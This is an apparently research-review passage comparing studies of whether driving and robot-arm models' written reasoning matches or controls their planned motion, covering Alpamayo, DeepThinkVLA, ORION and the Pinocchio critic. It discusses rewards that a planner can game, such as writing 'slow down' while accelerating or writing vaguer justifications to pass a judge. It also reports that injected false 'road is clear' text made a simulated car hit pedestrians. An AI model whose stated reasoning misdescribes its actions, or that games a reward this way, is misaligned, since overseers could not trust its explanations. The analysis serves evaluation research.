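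Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared the two public models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They selected scenes in which the text said the car would move left or right, then checked on which side the planned path ended. The sides matched in 59 of 121 scenes for Alpamayo 1 (49%) and in 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5 (46%), about what chance would give. The paths were more accurate in Alpamayo 1.5, however. On NVIDIA's set of challenging samples, the average error of the best of six sampled paths fell from 1.22 to 0.92 metres.

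Alpamayo's text often describes small moves, such as nudging left around a stopped truck, and the end of a path is a poor way to check such text. Over six seconds, the car can nudge left, return to its lane and follow a bend to the right, so its path ends on the right even though the text was accurate. AutoVLA, another driving model, matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset, but it may have been describing larger manoeuvres. On a second dataset, its "left" and "right" paths typically ended seven metres apart. The chance-level result therefore doesn't prove that Alpamayo's text and motion are unrelated, but it is no evidence that they agree more in the newer model.

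Karnik and colleagues put the share of correct reasoning in Alpamayo 1.5 at 75.9%. This figure is for the model after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the training improved the reasoning.

### One starting point, five rewards

Foutter and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison in which every version of their planner started from the same supervised checkpoint. The planner writes a scene description, a justification and two labels before its waypoints. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the human driver's path and speed, wrote the reasoning for the supervised examples.

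The researchers then applied GRPO to about 100,000 scenes from the United States. They kept the training settings the same and changed only the reward:

- The path-error reward is the average displacement error with a minus sign, so it's an action-accuracy reward.
- The judge of reasoning is an ordinary Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters. It compares the response with the annotated reasoning and the human driver's path, then gives a grade from 0 to 5, using the same grading instructions as Alpamayo's critic.
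- The reward for predictive text is high if the planner's own path becomes more probable once the text is there.
- The swap reward is high if the path is more probable after the planner's own text than after text written for other manoeuvres.
- The last reward adds together the path-error reward, a format score and the Pinocchio critic's verdicts on the five links between image, text and path.

Gemini then judged the finished planners on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. A response counted as consistent overall only if it passed all five checks.

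| Reward | ADE (m) | All five checks (%) | Description fits image (%) | Justification fits image (%) | Labels fit justification (%) | Path fits labels (%) | Path fits justification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 6.12 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Path error | 4.17 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 95.5 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Judge of reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
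| Predictive text | 5.55 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 67.5 | 95.2 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
| Swapped text | 4.20 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 75.5 | 95.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 86.4 | 97.3 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

On about 15,000 unseen scenes from the United States, overall consistency was highest with Pinocchio and lowest with predictive text, and the versions in between kept the same order.

### What the path-error reward changed

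Rewarding only the path raised overall consistency by almost 16 points, so training on motion made the responses more coherent. But most of the improvement came from the two checks that involve the path. Agreement between path and labels rose by 13.5 points and agreement between path and justification rose by 15.9 points, while the share of descriptions that fitted the image rose by only 3.7 points.

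This pattern suggests that the motion improved much more than the text. The planner learned its text from annotations that explain what a human driver did, so training that moves the path closer to the human driver's also makes it match the text better, even if the text stays the same. The small gain in the descriptions is probably real, since chance alone would rarely produce a gain that large over 20,000 scenes. It may come from the parameters that text and motion share.

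After this training, 57% of responses still failed at least one check. Almost half contained a scene description that Gemini judged false or unsupported by the image. The path error had fallen by about a third, so a developer who looked only at that metric wouldn't have noticed these failures.

Training with a reasoning judge improved the descriptions far more, from 48.0% to 76.9%. The judge grades how well the response matches an annotated description and justification, so it directly rewards accurate descriptions of the scene. The path error was only 0.11 metres higher than with the path-error reward.

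### Why rewarding predictive text failed

The reward for predictive text left the planner slightly less consistent than before reinforcement learning. For a path *â*, an observation *o* and a text *z*, the reward is

$$r_{\text{reason}} = \tanh\big(10\,[\log p(\hat a \mid o, z) - \log p(\hat a \mid o)]\big)$$

The path's log-probability is a sum over its 24 waypoints. If the text makes each waypoint 1% more probable, the difference in the brackets is 0.24 and the reward is 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. The reward is therefore nearly the same for text that helps a little and text that determines the manoeuvre.

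The reward also doesn't depend on what the words ordinarily mean. If "slow down" makes an accelerating path more probable, the planner earns the reward for writing "slow down" and accelerating. Agreement between the path and the labels fell from 60.1% to 51.6%, which is consistent with this problem.

Foutter and colleagues don't make clear whether they added the path-error reward to the other rewards they compared with Pinocchio. The swap reward contains no information about the human driver's path, yet path error fell nearly as much with it as with Pinocchio, so they almost certainly added the path-error reward in that case. Path error fell much less with the reward for predictive text, so either the path-error reward was missing or the predictive-text reward interfered with it.

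The swap reward gave almost the same overall consistency as the path-error reward (43.9% vs. 43.4%). The swap reward is meant to make the path depend on the text, but none of the five checks measures that dependence.

### How Pinocchio learned to check a response

Foutter and colleagues trained Pinocchio, which started as a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, on 40,000 responses in four equal groups. The first group consisted of Gemini's annotations and the second of the supervised planner's output. In the third, a program replaced one part of each response with the same part from another scene. In the fourth, Gemini introduced one subtle contradiction into each response, such as changing a crossing vehicle in the description to a parked one when the justification depended on the vehicle crossing.

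Gemini then used the camera image, an overhead view of the path and a chart of the planned speed to label five links in every response as consistent or inconsistent. The formal definition of consistency includes a link from the scene description to the justification, but Gemini was instructed to compare the justification directly with the image. A response could therefore pass even if its description and justification were unrelated, as long as both fitted the image.

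To find out whether Gemini's labels were reliable, four people labelled 100 of the responses. Gemini agreed with the majority in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the link, after the researchers excluded ties. These percentages overstate its skill when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance:

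$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Gemini agreed with the majority on the link between image and justification in 79 of 91 cases, but kappa was only 0.52. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Kappa was 0.68 for the scene description and between 0.73 and 0.83 for the other three links. The people's average kappa with one another was also low, at 0.53 for the justification and 0.48 for the description, so these two links are hard for people as well as Gemini to judge.

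Pinocchio learned to reproduce Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent links. It did worst on the description link (81%) and the justification link (78%), which may explain why the planner trained with Pinocchio did worse on those two links than the planner trained with the judge of reasoning.

### What the critic rewards and what it costs

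During reinforcement learning, Pinocchio estimates the probability *P*ₑ that each link *e* is consistent. The total reward is

$$r = -\text{ADE} + \sum_{e=1}^{5}\log P_e + r_{\text{format}}$$

The format score is 1 for a well-formed response and −10 otherwise. Because the sum uses logarithms, one bad link can outweigh four good ones. Suppose that two well-formed responses get these scores:

| Response | ADE (m) | Probability that each link is consistent | Sum of logarithms | Total reward |
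|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, less accurate path | 4 | 0.90 for all five | −0.53 | −3.53 |
| One contradiction, more accurate path | 2 | 0.95 for four, 0.05 for one | −3.20 | −4.20 |

The coherent response gets the higher reward although its path is two metres worse. In this example, the contradiction lowers the reward as much as nearly three metres of path error would.

With Pinocchio, overall consistency reached 61.4%, 18 points higher than with the path-error reward and 4 points higher than with the judge of reasoning. But the path error was 0.16 metres (about 4%) higher than with the path-error reward. Pinocchio also needs more computation, because it queries the critic five times for each of the 16 responses per scene.

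Some of the improvement must come from changes in the text, because the descriptions fit the images more often and the images stay the same. For the links that involve the path, either the text or the path could have changed. The slightly higher path error suggests that some paths moved away from the human driver's to fit the text.

Gemini judged the finished planners, but it had also written the original annotations and labelled Pinocchio's training data. Training against Pinocchio may therefore have taught the planner to write reasoning that Gemini tends to rate highly, as well as to be consistent. A larger test set wouldn't remove this weakness in the scores. The human labels reduce the concern, but they cover only responses collected before reinforcement learning.

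Gemini also has instructions to accept a justification that makes no specific claim about the motion, so a planner could raise its score by writing more vaguely, and the consistency figures wouldn't reveal it. People could check for this by comparing justifications from before and after training.

### Hazards painted into the image

Foutter and colleagues suspected that coherent reasoning helps most in rare situations. They took 66 of the German scenes and used Gemini to add a hazard to the front camera image, such as a fire on the road, a fallen cyclist or a car coming the wrong way. They ran each planner on both the original and altered images. Gemini then judged whether the text identified the hazard, whether the path changed sensibly, and whether text and path responded consistently.

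The paper gives its results as percentages, so the counts below are the whole numbers that fit them. The percentages for Alpamayo 1.5 fit 65 scenes better than 66.

| Planner | Text responds | Path responds | Consistent response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Trained with the judge of reasoning | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Trained on path error | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
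| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

The abstract describes the result as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, based on success in five scenes compared with three. The two models would have tied if one of the five had failed and Alpamayo 1.5 had succeeded in one more.

The separate columns also weaken the case that text and path responded together. The Pinocchio planner's text responded in 12 of the 66 scenes and its path in 21. If these responses were independent, both would occur in the same scene about four times (12 × 21 / 66). Gemini found a consistent response in five scenes, which is hardly more, though it judged this separately, so the comparison isn't exact.

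The difference in path responses, 21 scenes compared with 10, is less likely to be due to chance, but it could still come from the set-up. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the model normally receives four frames from each of four cameras. If the hazard appeared in only one of those images, the others would have shown a clear road.

In one scene with a painted cyclist, the planner trained on path error wrote that it should slow down, then planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. The Pinocchio planner wrote that it would brake and did. Such contradictions can matter for safety, but the test has too few successes to establish that Pinocchio prevents them.

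### Causal questions after driving training

A model might learn to explain ordinary driving well and still get worse at reasoning about what would happen if the scene were different. *CausalDriveBench*, published in September 2026, tests for this with 7,285 questions about real street scenes. In one example, a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian stands by the crossing and another car is parked on the right. The light affects the car now, the pedestrian would affect it if they stepped into the road, and the parked car is irrelevant. The model has to identify which objects matter and work out what would happen if, say, the light were red.

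Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a graph of causes for each scene. People reviewed every graph and corrected 46% of them. An independent check of 365 finished questions found three errors, so the answers appear reliable.

Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.6% for its backbone, Cosmos-Reason2. The benchmark makes the same comparison for two other driving models trained with reinforcement learning:

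| Driving model | Correct (%) | Backbone or close relative (%) | Change (points) | What reinforcement learning rewarded | What it updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenREAD | 63.8 | 66.0 | −2.3 | Answers to driving questions; path accuracy | Whole model |
| RecogDrive | 54.3 | 62.9 | −8.7 | Safe and comfortable driving in simulation | Path planner only |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9 | 70.6 | −33.7 | Reasoning grade; consistency; path quality | Whole model |

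*CausalDriveBench* suggests that the consistency reward caused Alpamayo's large loss of causal reasoning ability by discouraging correct statements about unusual situations. OpenREAD's reward for answers doesn't depend on its path, which would explain why OpenREAD kept nearly all of its ability. OpenREAD's training also rewarded path accuracy, so a motion reward doesn't have to damage causal reasoning.

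The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the consistency reward because the models differ in other ways. *CausalDriveBench* acknowledges that it covers only three such models and didn't retrain any of them with a different reward. OpenREAD was rewarded during training for its answers to driving questions, a task close to what the benchmark tests. RecogDrive's language model was frozen during reinforcement learning, so that stage can't have caused its decline. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because the benchmark compares RecogDrive, which uses InternVL3, with the newer InternVL-3.5.

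Alpamayo 1.5 also went through supervised training on a large amount of driving data before reinforcement learning. Without a score for the model between the two stages, we can't tell which one caused the decline, but the supervised stage could account for much of it. UniDrive-VLA lost 11.2 points relative to the backbone it shares with OpenREAD. The paper attributes this loss to the design of the model's reward, but doesn't list the model among those trained with reinforcement learning.

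Alpamayo's score is suspiciously low in any case, because it is below the 45.8% expected from random guessing on the benchmark's mix of yes-or-no and four-option questions, most of which are yes-or-no. A model that had only lost its causal reasoning should score about 45.8%. Something else must have lowered the score further, perhaps a preference for one answer or a failure to answer in the required format, since the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong. Alpamayo scored much higher, 66.4%, on a type of question for which the right answer is often "no". *CausalDriveBench* attributes this pattern in weak models to a habit of answering "no".

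The images were unfamiliar too. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 mainly on frames taken a tenth of a second apart by its own arrangement of cameras, and tested it only on such frames. The benchmark's frames are half a second apart and come from a different car. NVIDIA reports that the model scored 74.2 on LingoQA, another set of driving questions, so it hasn't entirely lost the ability to answer them, though its training data included LingoQA.

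Some evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond the answer format. Two language models graded the written reasoning on a scale from 0 to 2, and Alpamayo 1.5 averaged 0.71, while its backbone averaged 1.19. The cleanest test of the hypothesis would be to train the same supervised checkpoint with and without the consistency reward, then ask both versions the same questions.

Across the 13 models in the benchmark, accuracy on causal questions had almost no correlation with path error. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions, so good driving doesn't guarantee good answers. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

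*CausalDriveBench* also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning in one scene with five other texts, including one that called for emergency braking at a red light. The planned path stayed essentially the same each time. Manalu and colleagues tried similar replacements in many more scenes and found that changing the meaning of the text did change the model's path.

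## Does changing the text change the motion?

*CausalDriveBench* replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text in one scene, whereas Manalu and colleagues used 349 scenes. One scene is weak evidence, because the image may leave the car only one sensible path regardless of the text. More scenes help, but the choice of replacement texts and the method of measuring the change in motion matter just as much.

### How a text intervention works

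In a text intervention, the policy first receives an observation, writes its text and generates a motion as usual. The experimenter then replaces the text and has the policy generate its motion again with the same images, instruction and random seed. Keeping the seed the same is necessary because many policies build their motion from random noise, and different noise would change the motion even if the text stayed the same.

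Suppose that a driving policy has written that it will nudge left around a stopped truck. Each replacement tests something different:

| Replacement text | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own text, fed back in | No change | Whether the procedure itself alters the motion |
| Paraphrase | Move slightly left to pass the truck | Sensitivity to wording |
| Opposite decision | Nudge right around the truck | Sensitivity to meaning |
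| Gibberish or filler | A row of dots of the same length | Whether any text will do |
| No text | Empty | Whether the policy needs text at all |

The first row is a control. When *VLADriveBench* fed three driving models their own text, the two Alpamayo models planned exactly the same paths as before, and ORION's paths shifted by less than two millimetres.

Manalu and colleagues use the paraphrase as a baseline. For a scene *s*, let *d* be the average distance between the path planned with the replacement text *T* and the path planned with the policy's own text. They subtract the distance that a paraphrase causes in the same scene:

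$$\Delta_T(s) = d_T(s) - d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s)$$

If reversing the decision in the text moves the path by 0.8 metres and paraphrasing the text moves it by 0.2 metres, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres.

However, a distance doesn't show direction, so a car told to nudge right gets the same score whether its path shifts right or left. To show that a policy follows its text, a test must also measure whether the motion changes in the direction the text describes, for example whether the car covers less ground after text that calls for braking.

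Experimenters can hold the observation fixed for only one decision at a time. If editing the text changes the first action, the next image changes too, and after a few seconds the two runs can differ for reasons mostly unrelated to the text. Tests of single decisions measure the text's direct effect, and whole episodes show whether that effect matters for the task.

### A policy that reacts to text but not to its meaning

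ORION shows why the gibberish control is necessary. It writes a scene description, a list of important objects and a decision before it plans a path. When *VLADriveBench* only compared text with motion, ORION looked like the most consistent of the three models. Its text and motion agreed in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the situation, while agreement for the Alpamayo models sometimes fell below 50%.

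The benchmark then replaced ORION's text on an empty city road in a simulator and measured how much further or less far the car planned to travel in three seconds:

| Text given to ORION | Change in planned distance (m) |
|---|---|
| A text that ORION wrote in a run where it braked | −0.43 |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 |
| The word "depicts", three times | +0.23 |
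| Stop for a pedestrian in the lane | +0.19 |
| Stop for a red light | +0.22 |

ORION is clearly sensitive to its text, but shuffling the words barely changed the effect, and repeating one word had about twice the effect of the original text. The stated decision in the original text was to keep going in the same lane, not to brake. Texts that called for a stop made the car plan to travel further, and when ORION received the pedestrian text throughout a drive, its average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second.

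The length of the text seems to matter more than its content. Repeating "depicts" 150 times shortened the planned path by 3.7 metres. Similarly, on a different dataset, Manalu and colleagues found that giving ORION the opposite decision moved its path no more than a paraphrase did, although deleting the text had a small effect.

ORION therefore resembles policy C from the three-policy example, which moves according to the image and writes text that happens to match its motion. Someone who tested only the first text in the table would have concluded that ORION's reasoning controls its braking.

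### Correct, false and missing text in DeepThinkVLA

Karnik and colleagues ran the version of DeepThinkVLA trained with a success reward on the same 100 simulated episodes under eight conditions. They gave it correct text, false text, gibberish and no text, but no paraphrases. In four of the conditions, they inverted one kind of statement and left the rest alone, so that "is now holding" became "is now not holding", or "grasp" became "release".

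| Text | Success (%) | Change from own text, with 95% interval (points) | Chunks with a different gripper command (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | 86 | – | – |
| Correct | 89 | +3 (−2 to 8) | 19.1 |
| Grasp state inverted | 87 | +1 (−4 to 6) | 26.7 |
| Objects inverted | 87 | +1 (−5 to 7) | 25.8 |
| Positions inverted | 88 | +2 (−3 to 8) | 24.2 |
| Action inverted | 91 | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.8 |
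| Gibberish | 90 | +4 (−1 to 9) | 22.2 |
| None | 91 | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.6 |

The robot did at least as well with gibberish or no text as with a correct description of the scene. With only 100 episodes, the test could miss a moderate effect, up to roughly 10 points in either direction by Karnik and colleagues' estimate. But if the policy relied heavily on its text for control, telling it to release objects it should grasp would have caused far more failures than occurred.

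Individual commands changed in about a fifth to a quarter of the edited action chunks. How often they changed had little to do with what the edit meant, since inverting the stated action altered the gripper command about as often as removing the text, and gibberish altered it more often than either. Some of these differences may not come directly from the text, because after the first changed action the runs diverge and the robot sees different images. No edit changed the gripper's closest distance to its target by more than 1.3 millimetres on average.

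A larger experiment had the same outcome. Karnik and colleagues' method estimates, word by word, whether a passage will turn out to be correct and steers the policy toward words more likely to lead to a correct one. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper held an object rose from 69% to 90%, but the success rate over 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The new text turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, as one would expect if the text disturbed the motion without guiding it.

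### Stated grasps and finger movements

Karnik and colleagues also compared the text with the movement of the robot's fingers. About 81% of DeepThinkVLA's passages state an intention to grasp or release something. In 9.0% of these cases, the fingers moved as stated during the next action chunk, and in 14.9% they moved the opposite way. In the other 76.1%, they didn't move more than two millimetres.

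Because each action chunk covers only ten control steps, chunk length could explain most of the 76% of cases without finger movement. Suppose a task takes 150 steps, or 15 chunks, and requires one grasp and one release, each of which moves the fingers during one or two chunks. The fingers then move in two to four of the 15 chunks, or 13 to 27%. A policy that writes "pick up the cream cheese" throughout its approach will mostly write it before chunks with no finger movement, even if it follows its text perfectly. The observed share with movement, 23.9%, is within this range.

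Movements opposite to the text are harder to explain. After text that called for a release, the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in only 8.7%. One likely reason is that the text describes a later step than the robot has reached. In one example, DeepThinkVLA's text described the robot as already holding the cream cheese and called for placing it in a bowl, when the robot was still approaching. If the fingers then close, the movement is correct despite the text, which suggests that it came from the direct path from image to action.

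Steering the text raised the share of matching movements to 14.0% and lowered the share of opposite ones to 10.4%. The total share with any movement hardly changed, at 24.4%. This is consistent with the policy's text describing much the same finger movements more accurately. A clearer test would compare each stated intention with the next finger movement, however many chunks later it comes.

### A wrong instruction and a correct text

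A second study of DeepThinkVLA found that the model's text can have a very large effect. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) replaced each object name in both the instruction and the reasoning with another, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

They ran the main test on LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks all take place in the same scene with the same objects. The image therefore can't reveal whether the robot should turn on the stove or put the bowl on a plate. Each condition covered 600 episodes:

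| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Policy's own | 97.3 |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5 |
| Objects swapped | Policy's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Objects swapped | Correct | 59.3 |

The important comparison is between the last two rows. The instruction is equally wrong in both, but the correct reasoning recovers 47.8 points of lost success (95% interval 31.7 to 63.8). To produce that reasoning, the researchers gave the policy the correct instruction and the current image, then kept the text and discarded the actions. They then ran the policy again with the wrong instruction and the saved text, so the correct goal could affect the motion only through the text.

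Success improved on all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points. Trinh and colleagues had preregistered this comparison and the prediction that the correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. Success remained 38 points below that rate, so the wrong instruction probably still influenced the robot, though the conflict between the two texts may also have disrupted it.

Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test an empty text alongside the wrong instruction, so some of the recovery may come from removing a misleading text rather than supplying a correct one. Even a wrong instruction can contain clues. In "Turn on the cream cheese box", the words "turn on" fit only the stove in this scene, and a policy without misleading reasoning might have used that clue. Such clues seem unlikely to account for most of the 47.8 points, but a test with an empty text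 would show how much they contribute.

If the text can steer the robot, wrong text can make it fail. In the second row of the table, the instruction was correct, but swapping the objects in the reasoning lowered success by 20.8 points. The researchers looked at five of these episodes, all from the stove task. In the two failures, the text named cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it. In the three successes, the text named objects that weren't in the scene.

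### Goals and movements

Correct text makes no detectable difference in one of the two studies, but raises success from 11.5% to 59.3% in the other. These seemingly contradictory results are fairly consistent if DeepThinkVLA uses its text to identify the goal but takes the details of movement from the image.

On this account, Karnik and colleagues found no benefit because the instruction was correct in every episode. It already specified the task, and the policy's observations already showed the details of grip or position that the text described. Removing the text is harmless for the same reason. In Trinh and colleagues' study, the instruction named the wrong objects, and only the text named the right ones.

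Differences between tasks also support this. In an earlier round of tests, swapping objects in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three groups of LIBERO tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal. Karnik and colleagues describe a similar finding from the March 2026 version of the paper, that the policy's actions were sensitive to object names but not to spatial terms, the order of steps or the coherence of the text.

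The two studies' results differ slightly. Swapping objects lowered the success rate by about 8 points on average across the four groups. If Karnik and colleagues spread their 100 episodes evenly over the same groups, inverting the objects should have lowered it by a similar amount, but the largest drop within their interval is 5 points. The difference might arise because the edits were not identical or because the studies used different versions of the policy. Trinh and colleagues' normal success rate of 97.3% on LIBERO-Goal doesn't show which version they used, because Yin and colleagues report similar rates before and after reinforcement learning (96.8% and 96.4%).

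It is also puzzling that random text reduced success on LIBERO-Goal to 60.2% in Yin and colleagues' tests, although masking the text left it at 96.0%. The account explains this drop only if the random text named other objects. If the text was meaningless, the result also conflicts with the 100 episodes, in which gibberish did no harm. Trinh and colleagues found that swapped object names did more damage than random tokens, which suggests that a plausible but wrong goal harms performance more than nonsense does.

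A direct test on LIBERO-Goal would keep the instruction correct, change only the object in some texts and only the movement in others, and record which object the robot approaches. Trinh and colleagues scored only whether the robot achieved the original goal, so their results don't show how often it pursued the wrong object, except in the five episodes they watched.

### Text before or after the decision

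Experiments on driving models at the carmaker Li Auto suggest the same division between goals and movements. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on two tasks. One is to choose a navigation command, such as a direction. The other is to plan waypoints toward a target given in the prompt.

The researchers first replaced the model's reasoning with a fixed text that didn't match the scene. They then kept the model's own description but swapped the direction words for their opposites.

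| Text before the decision | Navigation score (F1, %) | Path error (ADE, m) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 72.1 | 1.83 |
| Mismatched | 11.8 | 2.00 |
| Directions inverted | 16.8 | 1.88 |

The model became far worse at choosing the command, but its path barely got worse. A text about direction nearly states the navigation command, so the model may simply repeat the text's conclusion. The waypoints require geometry that the text lacks, and the target is in the prompt. Path error is an imperfect measure here because a path can change without moving further from the human driver's, but a path that followed inverted directions would usually have a much larger error than this.

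Lin and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning raised the probability of the correct decision, compared with padding of equal length:

$$c_r = \log p(d \mid v, p, r) - \log p(d \mid v, p, \tilde r)$$

Here *d* is the correct decision, *v* the image, *p* the prompt, *r* the reasoning and *r̃* the padding. The average was 1.81 for navigation commands, so the reasoning made the correct command about six times as probable. For paths it was 0.09, an increase of about 9%.

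They then reversed the order, so that the model decides before it explains and the explanation can't influence the decision. The navigation score rose to 74.5%, above the 73.5% of a model trained without reasoning. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 manipulation tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 67.1% of trials when it reasoned first and 69.2% when it acted first.

These models differ in training as well as in the order of their output, so the order at run time may not explain the difference in their results. A driving model trained on an even mixture of both orders allows a fairer comparison, because the same parameters are used for both. It scored 71.7% when prompted to reason first and 74.0% when prompted to decide first. Reasoning produced after the decision can still be useful during training. One hypothesis is that learning to write text improves a model's internal representations.

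Reasoning first isn't always worse. A weaker model gained about five points from it. More concise, better organised reasoning raised the stronger model's score to 73.9% and cut its path error to 1.74 metres, the lowest that Lin and colleagues report for that model. Their preference for explaining afterwards is therefore partly a judgement that good reasoning takes a lot of resources to produce. But putting the text last also means that people can no longer correct the robot by correcting its text.

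### Alpamayo 1.5 and braking

Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to corrections to its text. In one scene that Karnik and colleagues tested, the car was about to turn left and its text cited a green light meant for traffic going straight. The left-turn arrow was yellow. When they supplied text that called for stopping at the arrow, the car slowed down, and the error of the best of six sampled paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

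On 730 separate test passages, their steering method raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. They also applied it to 888 simulated drives. On 300 clips classed as hard because the unsteered car strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path, the number with collisions fell from 46 (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%).

The hard clips were chosen because the original policy did badly on them. Some of those failures were bad luck, so a second attempt would often go better even without steering. A comparison method helps to rule out this explanation. It picked the best of four complete texts, using the same scoring model and a similar amount of computation, and the collision rate on the hard clips stayed at 15.3%. The benefit of steering doesn't extend to the easier clips. Over all 888 clips, the percentages correspond to 144 collisions before steering and 136 after it, so collisions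 on the 588 easier clips rose slightly, from 98 to 104.

The steered policy braked more. On the hard clips, it wrote 6,066 statements that called for slowing or stopping, up from 2,701 before steering. The total loss of speed after these statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. These totals are hard to interpret because they work out to only a few millimetres per second per statement, so they may be averages per clip. The car's excess speed over the recorded car is a clearer measure, and it fell from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second. Steering changes only the text, so the text must have caused the difference.

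*VLADriveBench* tests whether the motion changes in the direction the text implies. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian in the lane shortened Alpamayo 1.5's planned path over two seconds by 0.35 metres, text about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and text that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The effect accumulated, so a car that kept receiving the text about a stationary car had travelled 20 metres less than normal after six seconds. The benchmark didn't test Alpamayo with shuffled text or gibberish, but a general reaction to unfamiliar text wouldn't make the car slow down after one message and speed up after another.

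The text's influence on motion can also be dangerous. *VLADriveBench* placed obstacles on the road while repeatedly supplying text that said the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped when Alpamayo generated its own text, but with the false text it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, apparently because that obstacle was too conspicuous for the text to override. Alpamayo learned from real camera images, so the simulator's unfamiliar images probably made it rely on text more than it would on a real road.

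All the evidence that Alpamayo's motion changes in the way its text calls for is about speed. Manalu and colleagues found that changing the stated decision shifts its path about half a metre more than paraphrasing it does, but they measured only the size of the shift, not whether it matched the new decision. The shift was also modest, at 14 to 19% of the shift from blanking the cameras.

### Why the consistency reward can't take the credit

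Alpamayo's training included a consistency reward and DeepThinkVLA's didn't, so it is tempting to attribute the difference to that reward. But the two policies have little in common:

| | DeepThinkVLA | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Task success and format | Reasoning grade, consistency and path quality |
| Task | Handling objects on a table | Driving |
| Parameters | 2.9 billion | About 10 billion |
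| Source of the motion | The network that writes the text | A separate action expert |
| Motion generated at once | 10 control steps | 64 waypoints over 6.4 seconds |
| Text | Scene description and next subgoal | One sentence with a decision and its cause |
| Training data | Simulated demonstrations with generated reasoning | Real driving |

Several of these differences could explain the result even if the reward played no part. "Slow down" describes most of what a braking car has to do, whereas "grasp the bowl" leaves out nearly all the detail a gripper needs. A stated decision also has time to show up in the motion over six seconds of planned driving, but often not over ten control steps. DeepThinkVLA's instruction already states the goal, so its reasoning text has less to add.

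Other policies have learned to use text without a consistency reward. CoRAct benefited from external corrections before its consistency training. The navigation commands from Lin and colleagues' models depended heavily on text after supervised training.

### The same policy before and after reinforcement learning

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to run the same intervention on one policy before and after that training. The two public Alpamayo models come closest to allowing this comparison. The first three rows below, from *VLADriveBench*, give the change in planned distance over two seconds. The other rows, from Manalu and colleagues, give how much more the path moves, on average, than it does when the text is only paraphrased.

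| New text | Alpamayo-R1 (m) | Alpamayo 1.5 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.04 | −0.35 |
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.07 | −0.39 |
| Accelerate | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated with a fixed template | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| No text | 0.22 | Less than 0.01 |

Alpamayo 1.5 follows its text more reliably than Alpamayo-R1, which also responds in the right direction but usually much more weakly. *VLADriveBench* credits reinforcement learning with the improvement, and Manalu and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in that stage. But *VLADriveBench* also notes that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger backbone and more training data, and either could have made its action expert more responsive to text.

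For DeepThinkVLA, the closest evidence is the masking test by Yin and colleagues, in which hiding the text reduced performance about as much before reinforcement learning as after it. But masking can fail to detect that a policy depends on what the text means, as the last column of the table shows. Removing Alpamayo 1.5's text moves its path no more than a paraphrase does, but changing the decision in that text moves the path by about half a metre. A policy may rely on the image when the text is missing and still follow text that contradicts the image. Reinforcement learning could therefore have changed how DeepThinkVLA responds to false text without changing the masking results.

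None of these studies tests the same policy before and after reinforcement learning by changing only the meaning of its text. The planners that Foutter and colleagues trained with five rewards would suit such a test, because they started from the same supervised checkpoint. Giving the planners and the checkpoint the same paraphrases, opposite decisions and gibberish would show whether any of the rewards made the path follow the text.
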